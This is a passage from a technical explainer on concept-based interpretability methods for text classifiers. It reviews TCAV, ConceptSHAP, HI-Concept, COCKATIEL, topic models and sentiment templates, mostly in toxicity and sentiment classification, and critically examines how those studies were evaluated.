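The gain from DoE is large, but Nejadgholi and colleagues chose the best sizes using the EA test results, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they are. Surprisingly, adding 3,000 tweets helped more than adding all 16,000, perhaps partly because harmless text is defined differently in the two datasets. A rude tweet that does not attack Asians is labelled harmless in EA, while rude comments are labelled toxic in Wiki, so adding all of EA trains the classifier on conflicting labels. Nejadgholi and colleagues observe that DoE tends to select harmless tweets that the Wiki classifier already recognises as harmless. Part of DoE's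 advantage could therefore come from avoiding these conflicts, not from finding implicit abuse.

It is also unclear whether DoE measures explicitness. Under the linear approximation, the derivative for v is (z₁ + z₂ + z_new)/3 − b, so the new text affects its DoE only through its own logit. The paper's appendix supports this reading. Among tweets with low DoE, the classifiers recognised the harmless ones and missed the abusive ones, and among tweets with high DoE they did the opposite, so tweets with low DoE were mostly those the classifier predicted to be harmless. Adding the tweets with the lowest predicted probability of abuse, which requires no concept examples, would have been a useful comparison.

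### Meaning that a word list misses

The Wiki classifier handled the tweet "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus" correctly only after this retraining. The tweet has no profanity and no word that a general sentiment lexicon would mark as an insult, and a lexicon compiled before 2020 would not contain "wuhanvirus". The hostility comes from rejecting the neutral name of the disease in favour of one that blames a place. Annotators who followed the news in 2020 could recognise this and add the tweet to the concept examples without explaining which part of it was abusive.

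Adding "wuhanvirus" to the list would not solve the problem, because a sentence such as "calling it wuhanvirus is racist" (an invented example) contains the same word but opposes the abuse. EA has separate categories for tweets that argue against prejudice and tweets that discuss it, because the annotators judged how the words were used in each tweet.

But the CAV may not preserve the annotators' distinction. "Wuhanvirus" and "chinavirus" were among the 100 most frequent words in EA's abusive class, so the EA classifier's score of 0.87 for implicit abuse could largely reflect those names. The COVID-19 concept's score of 0.00 does not rule this out, because Nejadgholi and colleagues collected that concept's examples with neutral terms such as "covid" and "pandemic". A concept made of EA tweets that use the hostile names while criticising prejudice would test this.

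### Labour and disagreement

Finding 100 tweets to define a concept can require annotating many more. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, Nejadgholi and colleagues had to sort about 1,200 abusive tweets into explicit and implicit abuse, after other annotators had already labelled them as abusive. A new concept, such as abuse directed at another group, would require much of this work again.

Annotators also disagree about the labels. Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Vidgen and colleagues report kappa values for hostility from 0.22 to 0.66. Since most of the abuse in EA is implicit, these values give some indication of how hard implicit abuse is to label. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite earlier work that found low agreement on implicit abuse because recognising it sometimes takes specific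 knowledge. They give no agreement figure for their own division of abuse into explicit and implicit.

Annotator agreement varies widely between projects. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a study of cultural bias in hate speech datasets, lists an average kappa of 0.58 for the main categories of a collection of 25,000 Reddit entries, and 0.93 for a dataset labelled by ten trained annotators. Training can evidently help, though some categories are also easier to label. For implicit abuse, keeping only the texts on which all annotators agree would remove the subtle cases that made annotation worthwhile.

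### Content that comes with real texts

The two implicit concepts show how much the choice of source can matter. The same researchers applied the same rule to both datasets, yet the EA tweets scored 0.00 for both the Wiki and Founta classifiers, while the CH tweets scored 0.32 for Wiki and 0.19 for Founta. The CH tweets may be harsher in tone even without profanity, or they may differ in topic or target. The name "implicit abuse" covers both sets, so a reader cannot tell from it which of these differences changed the score.

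The study's main comparison, 0.96 against 0.00, also partly reflects a difference between the datasets, because most of the explicit tweets came from CH. Comparing explicit abuse with the implicit abuse from CH is fairer, and gives 0.96 against 0.32 for Wiki and 0.92 against 0.19 for Founta. The classifiers still respond more to explicit abuse, but the gap is smaller.

More recent work has the same problem. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) takes its examples of hate from tweets about the 2020 US election and keeps their hashtags and usernames. If one political camp wrote or received more of the hateful tweets, a vector computed from these examples would partly represent politics.

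### Reusing labels that already exist

Some researchers avoid new annotation by using labels that a dataset already has. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, took the subtypes in Civil Comments as concepts: obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. They studied a RoBERTa toxicity classifier and replaced the CAV with a second network g, which predicts the concepts. If f is the toxicity output, the score of one concept for one comment is

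CG = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²,

which estimates how much f changes per unit of change in the concept. This score, the concept gradient, does not require the concept to lie in a single direction.

Even when a dataset already has labels, someone must decide when a concept counts as present. Garg and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if more than half of its annotators had marked it as toxic, but counted a subtype as present if at least one annotator had marked it. By this rule, 49% of the training comments are insults. The comments with the highest scores for "sexually explicit" include "Seems a bit early for a gay pride parade?", and those for "threat" include "You truly have to be a fool to register your weapons in Canada." Garg and colleagues present these lists as evidence that the method captured the concepts, but the first example suggests that the "sexually explicit" concept also responds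 to mentions of gay people.

The paper's concept names also conflict between the training data and the test results, so the scores for individual concepts are hard to rely on. In the training data, 29% of comments are labelled "identity attack" and 11% "sexually explicit". In the test results, 29% are positive for "sexually explicit", and the shares for the other four concepts do not match the training data either. If the names were reassigned to match the training shares, the F1 for "sexually explicit" would fall from the reported 0.93 to 0.57.

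Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, reused the labels "obscene" and "insult" from the Wikipedia comments to test a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. They compared CAVs from a linear classifier with CAVs that amount to a difference of means. Over 30 runs, the average standard deviation of the TCAV score was 0.162 for the linear classifier and 0.000 for the difference of means, which confirms on a text classifier that the difference of means is more stable. But the concept examples were Wikipedia comments and the contrasting texts were random tweets, so even a stable CAV may partly represent the difference between Wikipedia and Twitter.

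Subtype labels also limit what a developer can learn, because a concept such as "insult" is nearly the same as toxicity. Sentiment or the mention of a religion would be more informative, but Civil Comments has no subtype for sentiment. Some of its labels are too rare to use. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) trains a toxicity model on seven labels and leaves "severe toxicity" out of its combined results, because the validation data contained few or no positive examples.

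*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes the same shortage in AI safety datasets, where existing labels give only coarse categories. According to the paper, expert labelling of concepts is practical in fields such as medical diagnosis but difficult for safety. The paper instead used a language model to list the relevant words and phrases in a safety dataset, which produced 483 concepts.

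## Concepts found by topic models and other automatic discovery

Developers can only annotate examples of concepts they have already thought of. A developer who does not suspect that a toxicity classifier responds to mentions of gay people will not collect examples of such mentions. Automatic methods find the concepts first, and people only have to name them. This removes most of the labelling, but nobody can choose in advance which concepts the methods will find.

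### Topics from word counts

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used topic model, needs only a collection of documents. It describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Suppose film reviews contained only three words and there were two topics:

| | plot | character | waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Topic B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

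LDA assumes that a reviewer produces each word by drawing a topic and then drawing a word from that topic. Suppose a review is 70% topic A and 30% topic B, and the word "waste" has probability 0.1 in topic A and 0.8 in topic B. The probability that any given word in the review is "waste" is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

In practice the topics and mixtures are unknown, so the algorithm searches for ones that make the actual documents probable. As a result, words that often occur in the same documents tend to end up in the same topic. The output is a set of unnamed word lists, and a person might name topic B "complaints" after seeing "waste" at the top of its list. The algorithm does not use word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same mixture.

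### What basketball players talk about

Oved, Feder and Reichart (2019), in *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*, used LDA to interpret neural networks. They collected 1,337 interviews with 36 NBA basketball players and trained classifiers to predict from an interview whether the player would be above or below his recent average in the next game on each of seven measures, such as fouls, points and shot distance. Their best text-only classifier, built on BERT, was right 57.5% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the measure, compared with 50.4% to 58.9% for always guessing the more common class.

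They fitted LDA to the interviews and chose the number of topics that gave the most coherent word lists, which was 36. For each measure, they selected the topic z with the highest value of

Σᵢ ŷᵢ θᵢ(z),

where θᵢ(z) is the share of topic z in interview i, and ŷᵢ is 1 if the classifier predicts "above average" and −1 if it predicts "below average". The topic for fouls had "aggressive", "defensively" and "guard" among its top words, and the topic for points had "fun", "star" and "enjoy". For six of the seven measures, the classifier's average confidence in "above average" rose steadily with the share of the selected topic.

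Oved and colleagues describe the selected topic as the one whose average share differs most between the two predictions, but their formula adds up the shares instead of averaging them. If a classifier predicts "above average" for 60 interviews and "below average" for 40, a topic that fills 30% of every interview scores 0.3 × (60 − 40) = 6. A topic that fills 10% of each interview in the first group and 5% in the second scores 0.1 × 60 − 0.05 × 40 = 4, although only its average share differs between the groups. This may be why the topics for the two shot-distance measures consist mostly of general words such as "get", "make", "game" and "night".

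Even with a better formula, a correlation would not show that the classifier uses the topic. An interview full of words like "aggressive" also differs from others in the player, the opponent, the stage of the season and the questions. With about 37 interviews per player, a classifier could learn to recognise players by their habits of speech and base its predictions on who is speaking. If some players talk about aggressive defence more than others, the topic would then correlate with the predictions without contributing to them. LDA would also not reveal if a classifier relied on something that occurs across all topics, such as negation.

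LDA cannot settle this because it never uses the classifier's predictions. Oved and colleagues point out that this separation makes it possible to compare several networks on the same topics. They found that the topics correlated more strongly with the BERT classifier's predictions than with those of an LSTM, an older kind of network. As with probes, only an intervention on the texts or the representations could show whether either network uses a topic. Feder, Oved and Reichart later pursued this with CausaLM, a method whose concepts include topics.

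### Concepts in the classifier's own representations

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, search for concepts inside the network. They divide a text into overlapping fragments x₁ to x_T, such as all sequences of ten consecutive words, and take the network's representation φ(x_t) of each one. A concept is a vector c_j of length 1 in the same space. It plays the same role as a CAV but is learned through training, without concept examples.

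A fragment's score for a concept is the dot product φ(x_t) · c_j, or 0 if that is below a threshold. Differences between low values are meaningless because a low value shows only that the fragment is not close to the concept. The vector v(x) concatenates the scores of all fragments, after each fragment's scores are rescaled.

The next question is how much of the classifier's work these scores can reproduce. A small network g translates v(x) back into representations, and the classifier's original final layers h compute a label from them. Completeness is

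η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_classifier − A_random),

where A_classifier is the accuracy of the original classifier, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy that any choice of g achieves from the concept scores. If guessing gives 50%, the classifier 90% and the concept scores 80%, completeness is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues train the concept vectors and g together, leaving the classifier unchanged. They maximise

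log h_y(g(v(x))) + λ₁ · (average of φ(x) · c_k) − λ₂ · (average of c_j · c_k).

The first term is the log-probability of the correct label y, which stands in for completeness. The λ₁ term averages over each concept and its K closest fragments, and pulls every concept toward a tight group of similar fragments. The λ₂ term covers pairs of different concepts and pushes them apart. These two terms form the regulariser, which is meant to make the concepts coherent and distinct.

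Nejadgholi and colleagues' complaint that earlier work was limited to topics fits the basketball study, but Yeh and colleagues did not run a topic model on their texts. They only compared their objective to that of a *supervised* topic model, which learns topics and a label predictor at the same time. In their analogy, a concept score corresponds to the share of a topic. But unlike a concept vector, which is a direction in one particular network, a topic is a list of word probabilities that does not depend on the classifier being studied.

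The first test of the method used generated images for which the relevant shapes were known. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, and only five of these determined the labels. Participants looked at the image pieces closest to each discovered concept and chose the shape that the pieces had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from this method's concepts, and an average of 3.0 from the concepts found by the earlier automatic method of Ghorbani and colleagues.

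### Concepts that matter only together

Several labels in that test depended on combinations of shapes, which a TCAV score can miss. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), where a text is positive if exactly one of two properties is present. If each property is present in half the texts, independently of the other, knowing only one of them is no better than guessing. Each property therefore has a completeness of 0 alone, but the two together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues generalize this to a label that depends on m properties, where any m − 1 of them do not help predict it.

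The smooth function f = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ represents XOR. Its derivative with respect to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is 1 when the second property is absent and −1 when it is present. The derivative is positive for half the texts, so the TCAV score is 0.5, about what random concepts get with linear CAVs. A researcher would conclude that the first property does not matter, although changing it always reverses the label.

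To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues apply the same averaging that SHAP uses for words. The importance of concept i, its ConceptSHAP value, is

sᵢ = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. The second bracket is the completeness gained by adding concept i to the set, and the factorials give the weight of each set. In the XOR example, adding a property to the empty set gains 0 and adding it to the other property gains 1. Each case has a weight of 1/2, so both properties get 0.5. The values always add up to the completeness of the whole set. Later papers often use the name ConceptSHAP for the entire method, including the search for concepts.

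### Four concepts for film reviews

For text, Yeh and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and a four-layer convolutional neural network (CNN) with 90% accuracy. They searched for four concepts in ten-word fragments and obtained a completeness of 0.97. To check that the concepts affect the predictions, for each concept they took the 500 closest fragments and appended five of them, chosen at random, to every test review. Without the added fragments, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

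| Concept | Frequent words in the 500 closest fragments | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after appending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), ever (69), awful (42), waste (34) | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not (58), too (23), even (19), 2 (16), never (14) | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies (19), like (18), love (15), good (12) | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent (50), perfectly (19), wonderful (19) | 0.141 | 0.678 |

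The appending test shows that the classifier reacts to these fragments as expected, but five strongly negative phrases would probably lower the prediction wherever they came from. Appending random fragments from negative reviews would have shown whether the discovered ones have any special influence. The result also does not match the importance values, since concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP value but moved the average by only 0.15, compared with 0.41 for concept 1. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative sentences that concept 1 does not cover. ConceptSHAP would then reflect how much a concept adds to the others rather than how strongly the classifier reacts to it.

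The four ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.90, but by the formula their sum should equal the completeness, 0.97. The gap may arise because Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression. They could have calculated them exactly, since four concepts have only 16 subsets.

A completeness of 0.97 means that the concept scores gave an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89, almost as good as the classifier's original 0.90. Both accuracies measure agreement with the reviews' true labels, so a high completeness does not guarantee that the reconstruction agrees with the classifier on individual reviews. If the two made their errors on different reviews, they would agree on only about 79% of all reviews. Real agreement is probably higher, since both use the same final layers.

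The reconstruction also receives four scores for every ten-word fragment, rather than just four per review. A 215-word review contains 206 such fragments, so g could have about 800 inputs. A flexible g with that many inputs might do well even with poorly chosen concepts. Repeating the measurement with four random directions would show how much of the 0.97 depends on the discovered concepts.

### Explaining the label by the label

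The larger problem is that the concepts mostly show that the classifier labels a review negative when it contains negative passages, which a developer would have assumed before running the method. Concepts 1 and 2 are strong and mild criticism, and concept 4 is strong praise. Yeh and colleagues describe concept 3 as mostly positive but also as talk about the plot without direct praise or criticism. It seems the least coherent of the four, since its most frequent word occurs only 19 times in 500 fragments.

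This result follows from the objective, which rewards concepts for predicting the label. In a network trained to separate two classes, the direction that best predicts the label is the one that separates them. The method would find concepts such as acting, plot or the mention of a director only if adding them to plain praise and criticism improved the prediction of the label.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found the same tendency in a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. They extracted ten concepts from each of several layers. Concepts from the last layer largely matched the classes, with one each for sports, technology and politics. In the ninth layer, one concept was about government, another was about China, and a third was mostly adjectives. The concepts' word lists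 became more coherent toward the last layer, so the easiest concepts to understand were also the closest to the labels. Removing a concept had the largest effect when the number of concepts was close to the number of classes.

In the film-review result, the frequent words of concept 2 include "2" and "1", and one of its closest fragments is about a film that "would earn at least 2 or 3". The classifier may have learned to use the ratings that some reviewers write into their text, which a developer might not expect. Those ratings would not help it with reviews that lack them. A developer could check this simply by deleting the numbers from the test reviews and measuring the accuracy again.

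The complaint about topics therefore partly applies here, even though the method involves no topic model. Users cannot choose which concepts to test. Someone who wants to know whether a toxicity classifier responds to religion can only run the search and see whether it finds religion. If it doesn't, the classifier may ignore religion, the information may be spread over several concepts, or the search may have stopped at too few concepts. Someone must also name each concept found. A developer could get around the first limitation by using discovery only for ideas. After noticing the ratings, for example, they could collect sentences with and without ratings and compute an ordinary TCAV score.

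### Removing a concept to see what changes

HI-Concept, a method by Zhao and colleagues, addresses the problem that a discovered concept can merely correlate with what the classifier uses. Their example is the sentence "The film is a hot mess!" Because "hot" often occurs next to "mess" in negative reviews, a search may find a concept that looks like "weather". This concept's score helps to recover the prediction, but removing the concept would not change the prediction.

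HI-Concept keeps the earlier objective but replaces the true labels with the classifier's own predictions, and it adds two terms. One penalises the squared difference between the original representation and the one that g reconstructs. The other rewards concepts whose removal changes the output. To measure this change, the algorithm sets the scores of randomly chosen concepts to 0, passes the rest through g and the final layers, and compares the output with and without the removed concepts. Zhao and colleagues turn this term on only halfway through training, because learning both goals at once usually lowers accuracy.

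They compared methods by how often the reconstruction agrees with the classifier's predictions. One baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the representations vary most, without using the labels. The table gives the agreement on IMDB for a small transformer trained from scratch, a BERT classifier, and two generative language models that answer with a label, T5 and Llama-7B. Every method used ten concepts.

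| Classifier | ConceptSHAP | PCA | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 84.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| BERT | 95.8% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| T5 | 0.0% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Llama-7B | 18.8% | 95.2% | 87.9% |

The older method failed on the two generative models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' larger set of possible outputs, which includes words that are not labels. The good results from 2019 therefore do not automatically extend to generative models, although more tuning might have helped. PCA did well on all four models even though nothing in it makes its directions meaningful to people, so high agreement is poor evidence that a method has found concepts in any ordinary sense.

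Zhao and colleagues also list completeness values, but these cannot follow the original formula. On the news articles, PCA reproduced 99.99% of the small transformer's predictions, so the formula would give a completeness of almost 100%, but the listed value is 67%. Their IMDB values, which range up to about 64%, are therefore not comparable with the earlier 0.97.

HI-Concept's clearest advantage was in the removal test. On IMDB with Llama-7B, removing one concept changed the agreement by 28.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for ConceptSHAP. But this advantage is expected, because HI-Concept is trained to produce large effects of this kind. The test also measures how much the reconstruction depends on a concept's score, which can differ from how much the classifier depends on the concept. If two concepts both capture harsh criticism, g can use either score, so removing one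 at a time changes little even though the classifier relies heavily on harsh criticism. A small effect therefore does not prove that a concept, like "weather", merely occurs alongside what the classifier uses.

### Splitting representations into parts

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, do without the label in their search. They collect whole texts or sentences that the classifier assigns to one class and stack their representations as the rows of a matrix A. They then look for two smaller matrices with

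A ≈ U Wᵀ,

where no entry of U or W is negative. The columns of W are the concepts, and each row of U gives the amounts in which one text contains them. If the concepts were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), a text with the representation (2, 3, 1) would contain 2 units of the first and 1 unit of the second. Since amounts cannot be negative, concepts can only add to each other and never cancel out, which makes it easier to read them as parts of a text.

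The drawback is that the representations must not contain negative numbers either. Jourdan and colleagues added an activation function to their RoBERTa classifiers to turn negative values into 0. A developer with an existing classifier could apply the method unchanged only if some layer near the end already outputs no negative values.

To measure importance, they multiply the amounts in U by random factors many times, run the final layers on the results and observe how the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of that variation that would remain, on average, if all the other factors were fixed. Unlike a TCAV score, it captures the effects of concepts in combination. If the answer is the XOR of two properties that are randomly switched on and off, each property has an index of 1, because switching either one always changes the answer. To see what a concept is about, they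 delete one word or clause at a time from a text and calculate how much the amount of the concept falls.

Jourdan and colleagues tested the concepts on beer reviews. The classifier predicted only whether the overall rating was above 3 out of 5, but in 994 reviews people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, they chose the one of 20 concepts that best matched the marked passages. F1 averaged 47%, against 41% for the best competing method, and ranged from 32% for palate to 69% for appearance. The classifier had thus learned something about a beer's appearance without any labels for it. But choosing the best concept on the same reviews used for scoring inflates the scores. Precision also averaged only 41%, so most of the text that a concept highlighted was not about the aspect. As Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge, a match also does not show that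 the classifier uses the aspect.

On IMDB, the three most important concepts for negative reviews were named "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". These concepts still reflect the sentiment label even though the search did not use it, presumably because the representations came from near the end of a network trained to predict that label.

A sparse autoencoder performs a similar decomposition with many more parts. It is a small network that learns to write a representation as

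r ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M,

where b is a constant vector and the d's are directions. M can be in the thousands, but only a few of the amounts a differ from 0 for any one text. Researchers have used the technique mainly to study large language models. In a text classifier, it would leave room for narrow concepts, such as numerical ratings in film reviews, that a set of four or 20 is likely to merge with something broader. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and not relevance to the label, so one would still have to test which directions affect the prediction, and find names for thousands of them.

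### Models that learn their concepts during training

The methods so far explain a classifier that already exists. Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, instead train a new classifier that must base its predictions on concepts. For each concept, their model selects an excerpt of three to ten words and decides whether the concept is present. It then predicts the label from these yes-or-no decisions alone. To keep the concepts distinct, training also rewards the model when a second classifier can tell which concept an excerpt belongs to. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, this second classifier was 78% accurate, compared with 31% without the reward. The constraint lowers the model's accuracy somewhat, to 87.5% on the news categories, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary LSTM.

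ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings introduced in 2021, builds on this idea. According to Jourdan and colleagues, it adds constraints that make concepts more distinct and discards unneeded ones. It was the best competing method on the beer reviews, with an accuracy of 91.4% to COCKATIEL's 95.2%. Such models show their own reasoning more directly, as do concept bottleneck models, which predict the label from concepts that someone has specified. But a developer cannot use them to find out what a different classifier, already in use, relies on.

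### Finding names

All these methods return words, fragments or highlighted passages that someone then has to name. The explanation a user reads depends on that name, which can be wrong. For example, Oved and colleagues interpret the words "fun", "star", "enjoy" and "fan" as joyfulness and conclude that their classifier links positive feeling with scoring points. But the words could also come from interviews about the All-Star Game, an exhibition match. If so, the classifier may have learned something about the occasion rather than the player's mood.

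Jourdan and colleagues named their concepts by hand and concede that the names depend on who looks at them. They suggest using topic models to make the naming more objective, but a topic model returns another list of words that needs a name. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to summarise each list of keywords in a short phrase. This is fast, and anyone can repeat it with the same prompt, but a language model will readily produce a phrase for a list of words that have no idea in common.

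*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* makes naming concepts part of training. Its method, ECO-Concept, is a classifier in which concepts compete for each word of a text, and the total attention each concept receives determines the label. Partway through training, GPT-4o describes each concept from ten examples. A smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, gets only the description and highlights the words in new texts that the concept should apply to. The algorithm then adjusts the concepts to reduce the difference between these highlights and the classifier's attention. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes the attention to that concept toward 0.

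A good test of a concept's description is whether someone can use it to predict where the concept will appear in new texts. One could apply this test to any of the methods above, with people making the predictions instead of language models if necessary. For example, interpreting the topic as joyfulness would fail the test if interviews with a cheerful tone contained little of the topic.

ECO-Concept did well in comparisons with 20 concepts per method. A language model judged how many of the concepts had a clear meaning, and participants tried to pick the odd one out of four texts, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

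| | ConceptSHAP | COCKATIEL | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear meaning, film reviews | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| Clear meaning, beer reviews | 35% | 55% | 85% |
| Odd one found, film reviews | 63% | 83% | 90% |
| Odd one found, beer reviews | 48% | 63% | 75% |

The first two rows favour ECO-Concept because a language model's judgments had already shaped its concepts, but the human results show the same pattern. ECO-Concept also matched the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, at 93.7% on the film reviews. In most cases in the table, more than half of the older methods' concepts were hard to interpret. Only 30% of ConceptSHAP's 20 concepts for film reviews were distinct.

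ECO-Concept's concepts are clear because it is a new classifier, trained to avoid concepts that a language model cannot describe. This limits its use for auditing an existing classifier, which may rely on such concepts. An accurate explanation of that classifier would have to include them.

Whether the explanations help people is less certain. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, four doctoral students guessed how a BERT classifier would label news articles, and were right 72.5% of the time without help, 80.5% with HI-Concept and 68.5% with ConceptSHAP. They saw the articles without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to the gain with HI-Concept. In a similar test on news articles in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, ConceptSHAP instead raised accuracy, from 70.8% to 78.3%. ConceptSHAP's explanations made participants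 less confident in their answers in both studies, with confidence falling from 4.44 to 3.80 in the second.

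## Concepts defined by minimal templates

Nejadgholi and colleagues used templates, which were meant to let developers choose the concept, as annotation does, without anyone reading and judging whole texts. In their 2022 study of the toxicity classifier, they filled the slot in one very short sentence, "They are [word]", with adjectives that people had already rated as positive or negative.

### One concept set from start to finish

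The ratings come from the NRC-VAD lexicon, which scores 20,007 English words for valence (how positive or negative a word is), arousal (how active or calm) and dominance (how powerful or weak). The templates use only the valence scores.

The scores come from *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018), in which annotators saw four words at a time and chose the most positive and the most negative. Each word appeared in eight groups of four, and at least six people judged each group, so each word received at least 48 judgments. A word's score is the share of judgments in which people chose it as most positive minus the share in which they chose it as most negative. A word chosen as most positive in 3 of 48 judgments and as most negative in 27 would score (3 − 27)/48 = −0.5.

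The published lexicon puts these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where "love" has 1.000 and "toxic" has 0.008. Nejadgholi and colleagues converted each score v back to a scale from −1 to 1, which amounts to calculating 2v − 1, so "toxic" becomes −0.984. They then divided the scale into five levels:

| Sentiment level | Valence |
|---|---|
| Very negative | −1 to −0.75 |
| Negative | −0.75 to −0.25 |
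| Neutral | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Positive | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Very positive | 0.75 to 1 |

To fill the levels, they took the words that occur mainly as adjectives in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and sorted them by frequency. For each level, they then picked by hand the 100 most frequent adjectives that can describe people. Putting the 100 very negative adjectives into the template gives 100 sentences, such as "They are terrible", which are the concept examples for very negative sentiment.

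The rest of the calculation follows the averaged version of TCAV. Each CAV is averaged from 50 sentences drawn at random from the 100. Nejadgholi and colleagues computed 100 CAVs for each concept and tested each one on 1,000 random tweets.

### The argument for a short sentence

The case for templates has three steps:

1. A frame as short as "They are …" adds very little meaning of its own.
2. Sentences that combine this frame with words from one sentiment level therefore share only that level of sentiment.
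3. A CAV computed from these sentences therefore represents that level of sentiment and nothing else.

The argument responds to a problem with collected examples that Tong and Kagal (2020) found when using pictures in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*. They trained image classifiers to tell doctors from nurses and basketball players from volleyball players, and used TCAV to test whether the classifiers relied on gender. They defined each gender concept with 100 pictures from Google's image search. Tong and Kagal point out that such a concept is a "bag of concepts", since a picture of a man may also show a white shirt, an office and the man's ethnicity. Most of the people in their pictures were white, and they concluded that this had raised the TCAV scores for volleyball because the concept measured race and gender together.

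The scores need some caution. Tong and Kagal used women as the contrasting examples for "men" and vice versa, so the two CAVs should point in opposite directions and the two scores for a class should add up to about 100%. For the doctor class they add up to at least 149% in all five models, which the described procedure does not explain. But the racial imbalance is visible in the pictures without the scores.

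Collecting more pictures from the same source would not have helped. In tests on synthetic data, *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) found that this kind of bias does not disappear as the number of examples grows. If nine in ten pictures of men show white men, about nine in ten still will in a set of 10,000. Researchers can balance the pictures for race, but they would still need to balance them for age, clothing and background, and each added property multiplies the number of groups to fill. With a template, the researcher starts from a sentence that mentions none of these properties.

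### What the sentences still share

Whether the argument works depends on what an average keeps. As a simplification, suppose that the representation of a template sentence is a sum of three parts,

rᵢ = a + s + eᵢ,

where a is common to all sentences with this frame, s represents the sentiment level, and eᵢ is whatever else is particular to adjective i. Averaging 50 sentences gives

v = a + s + (e₁ + … + e₅₀)/50.

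If the particular parts are unrelated to each other, their average is about 1/√50, or one seventh, the size of a single one. A CAV from 50 adjectives therefore depends much less on any one word than a CAV from "terrible" alone. This supports using many words in one frame. But the average keeps all of a, which includes both the frame and the offset that averaged CAVs share, so the third step of the argument is not literally true.

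The five levels make it easy to remove what the template sentences have in common. Subtracting the average for neutral adjectives from the average for very negative ones cancels the effects of the frame, the sentence length and the fact that all the adjectives describe people, leaving mostly the difference in sentiment. The template supplies matching neutral sentences automatically, whereas a researcher working with real comments would have to search for them. Nejadgholi and colleagues did not subtract the averages, but they did use scores for the neutral sentences as a control.

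The second step of the argument also has a gap, because the words on a list can share more than the property they were chosen for. In the NRC-VAD lexicon, valence correlates with dominance at 0.49 and with arousal at −0.27, so very negative words tend to suggest weakness and, to some extent, agitation. A CAV for very negative sentiment may partly represent these properties, even if the frame adds nothing. Since the lexicon contains all three scores, a researcher could reduce this problem by choosing negative and neutral adjectives with similar arousal and dominance.

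The adjectives also always appear at the end of the sentence. In Captum's "positive adjectives" tutorial, the words instead appear at different positions among the filler so that the concept does not depend on location. In a template, the neutral sentences control for position because their adjectives are in the same place.

The boundaries between levels are only approximate, despite the decimals. Mohammad randomly split the judgments in half and calculated valence scores from each half. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, so another group of similar annotators would produce nearly the same order. But the correlation with the valence scores in an older lexicon, whose annotators rated words from 1 to 9, is only 0.81, so using that lexicon would move some adjectives to a neighbouring level.

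### Scores for six labels

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested the overall toxicity label and five subtypes. They left out "severe toxicity" because only eight training comments had a value above 0.5 for it. They also added two control concepts. The first, made by putting profane words from a public list into the same template, should score high for some labels, since the classifier's developers had already reported that it reacts strongly to profanity. The second, a set of random tweets, should score low for all labels. The table shows the mean TCAV scores, with standard deviations above 0 in brackets.

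| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Profane | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.47 (0.26) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 (0.02) | 0 |
| Insult | 0.92 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.14) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 (0.02) | 0 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (0.10) | 0 |
| Sexually explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 (0.18) | 0 |
| Identity attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 (0.03) | 0 |
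| Threat | 0.01 (0.03) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

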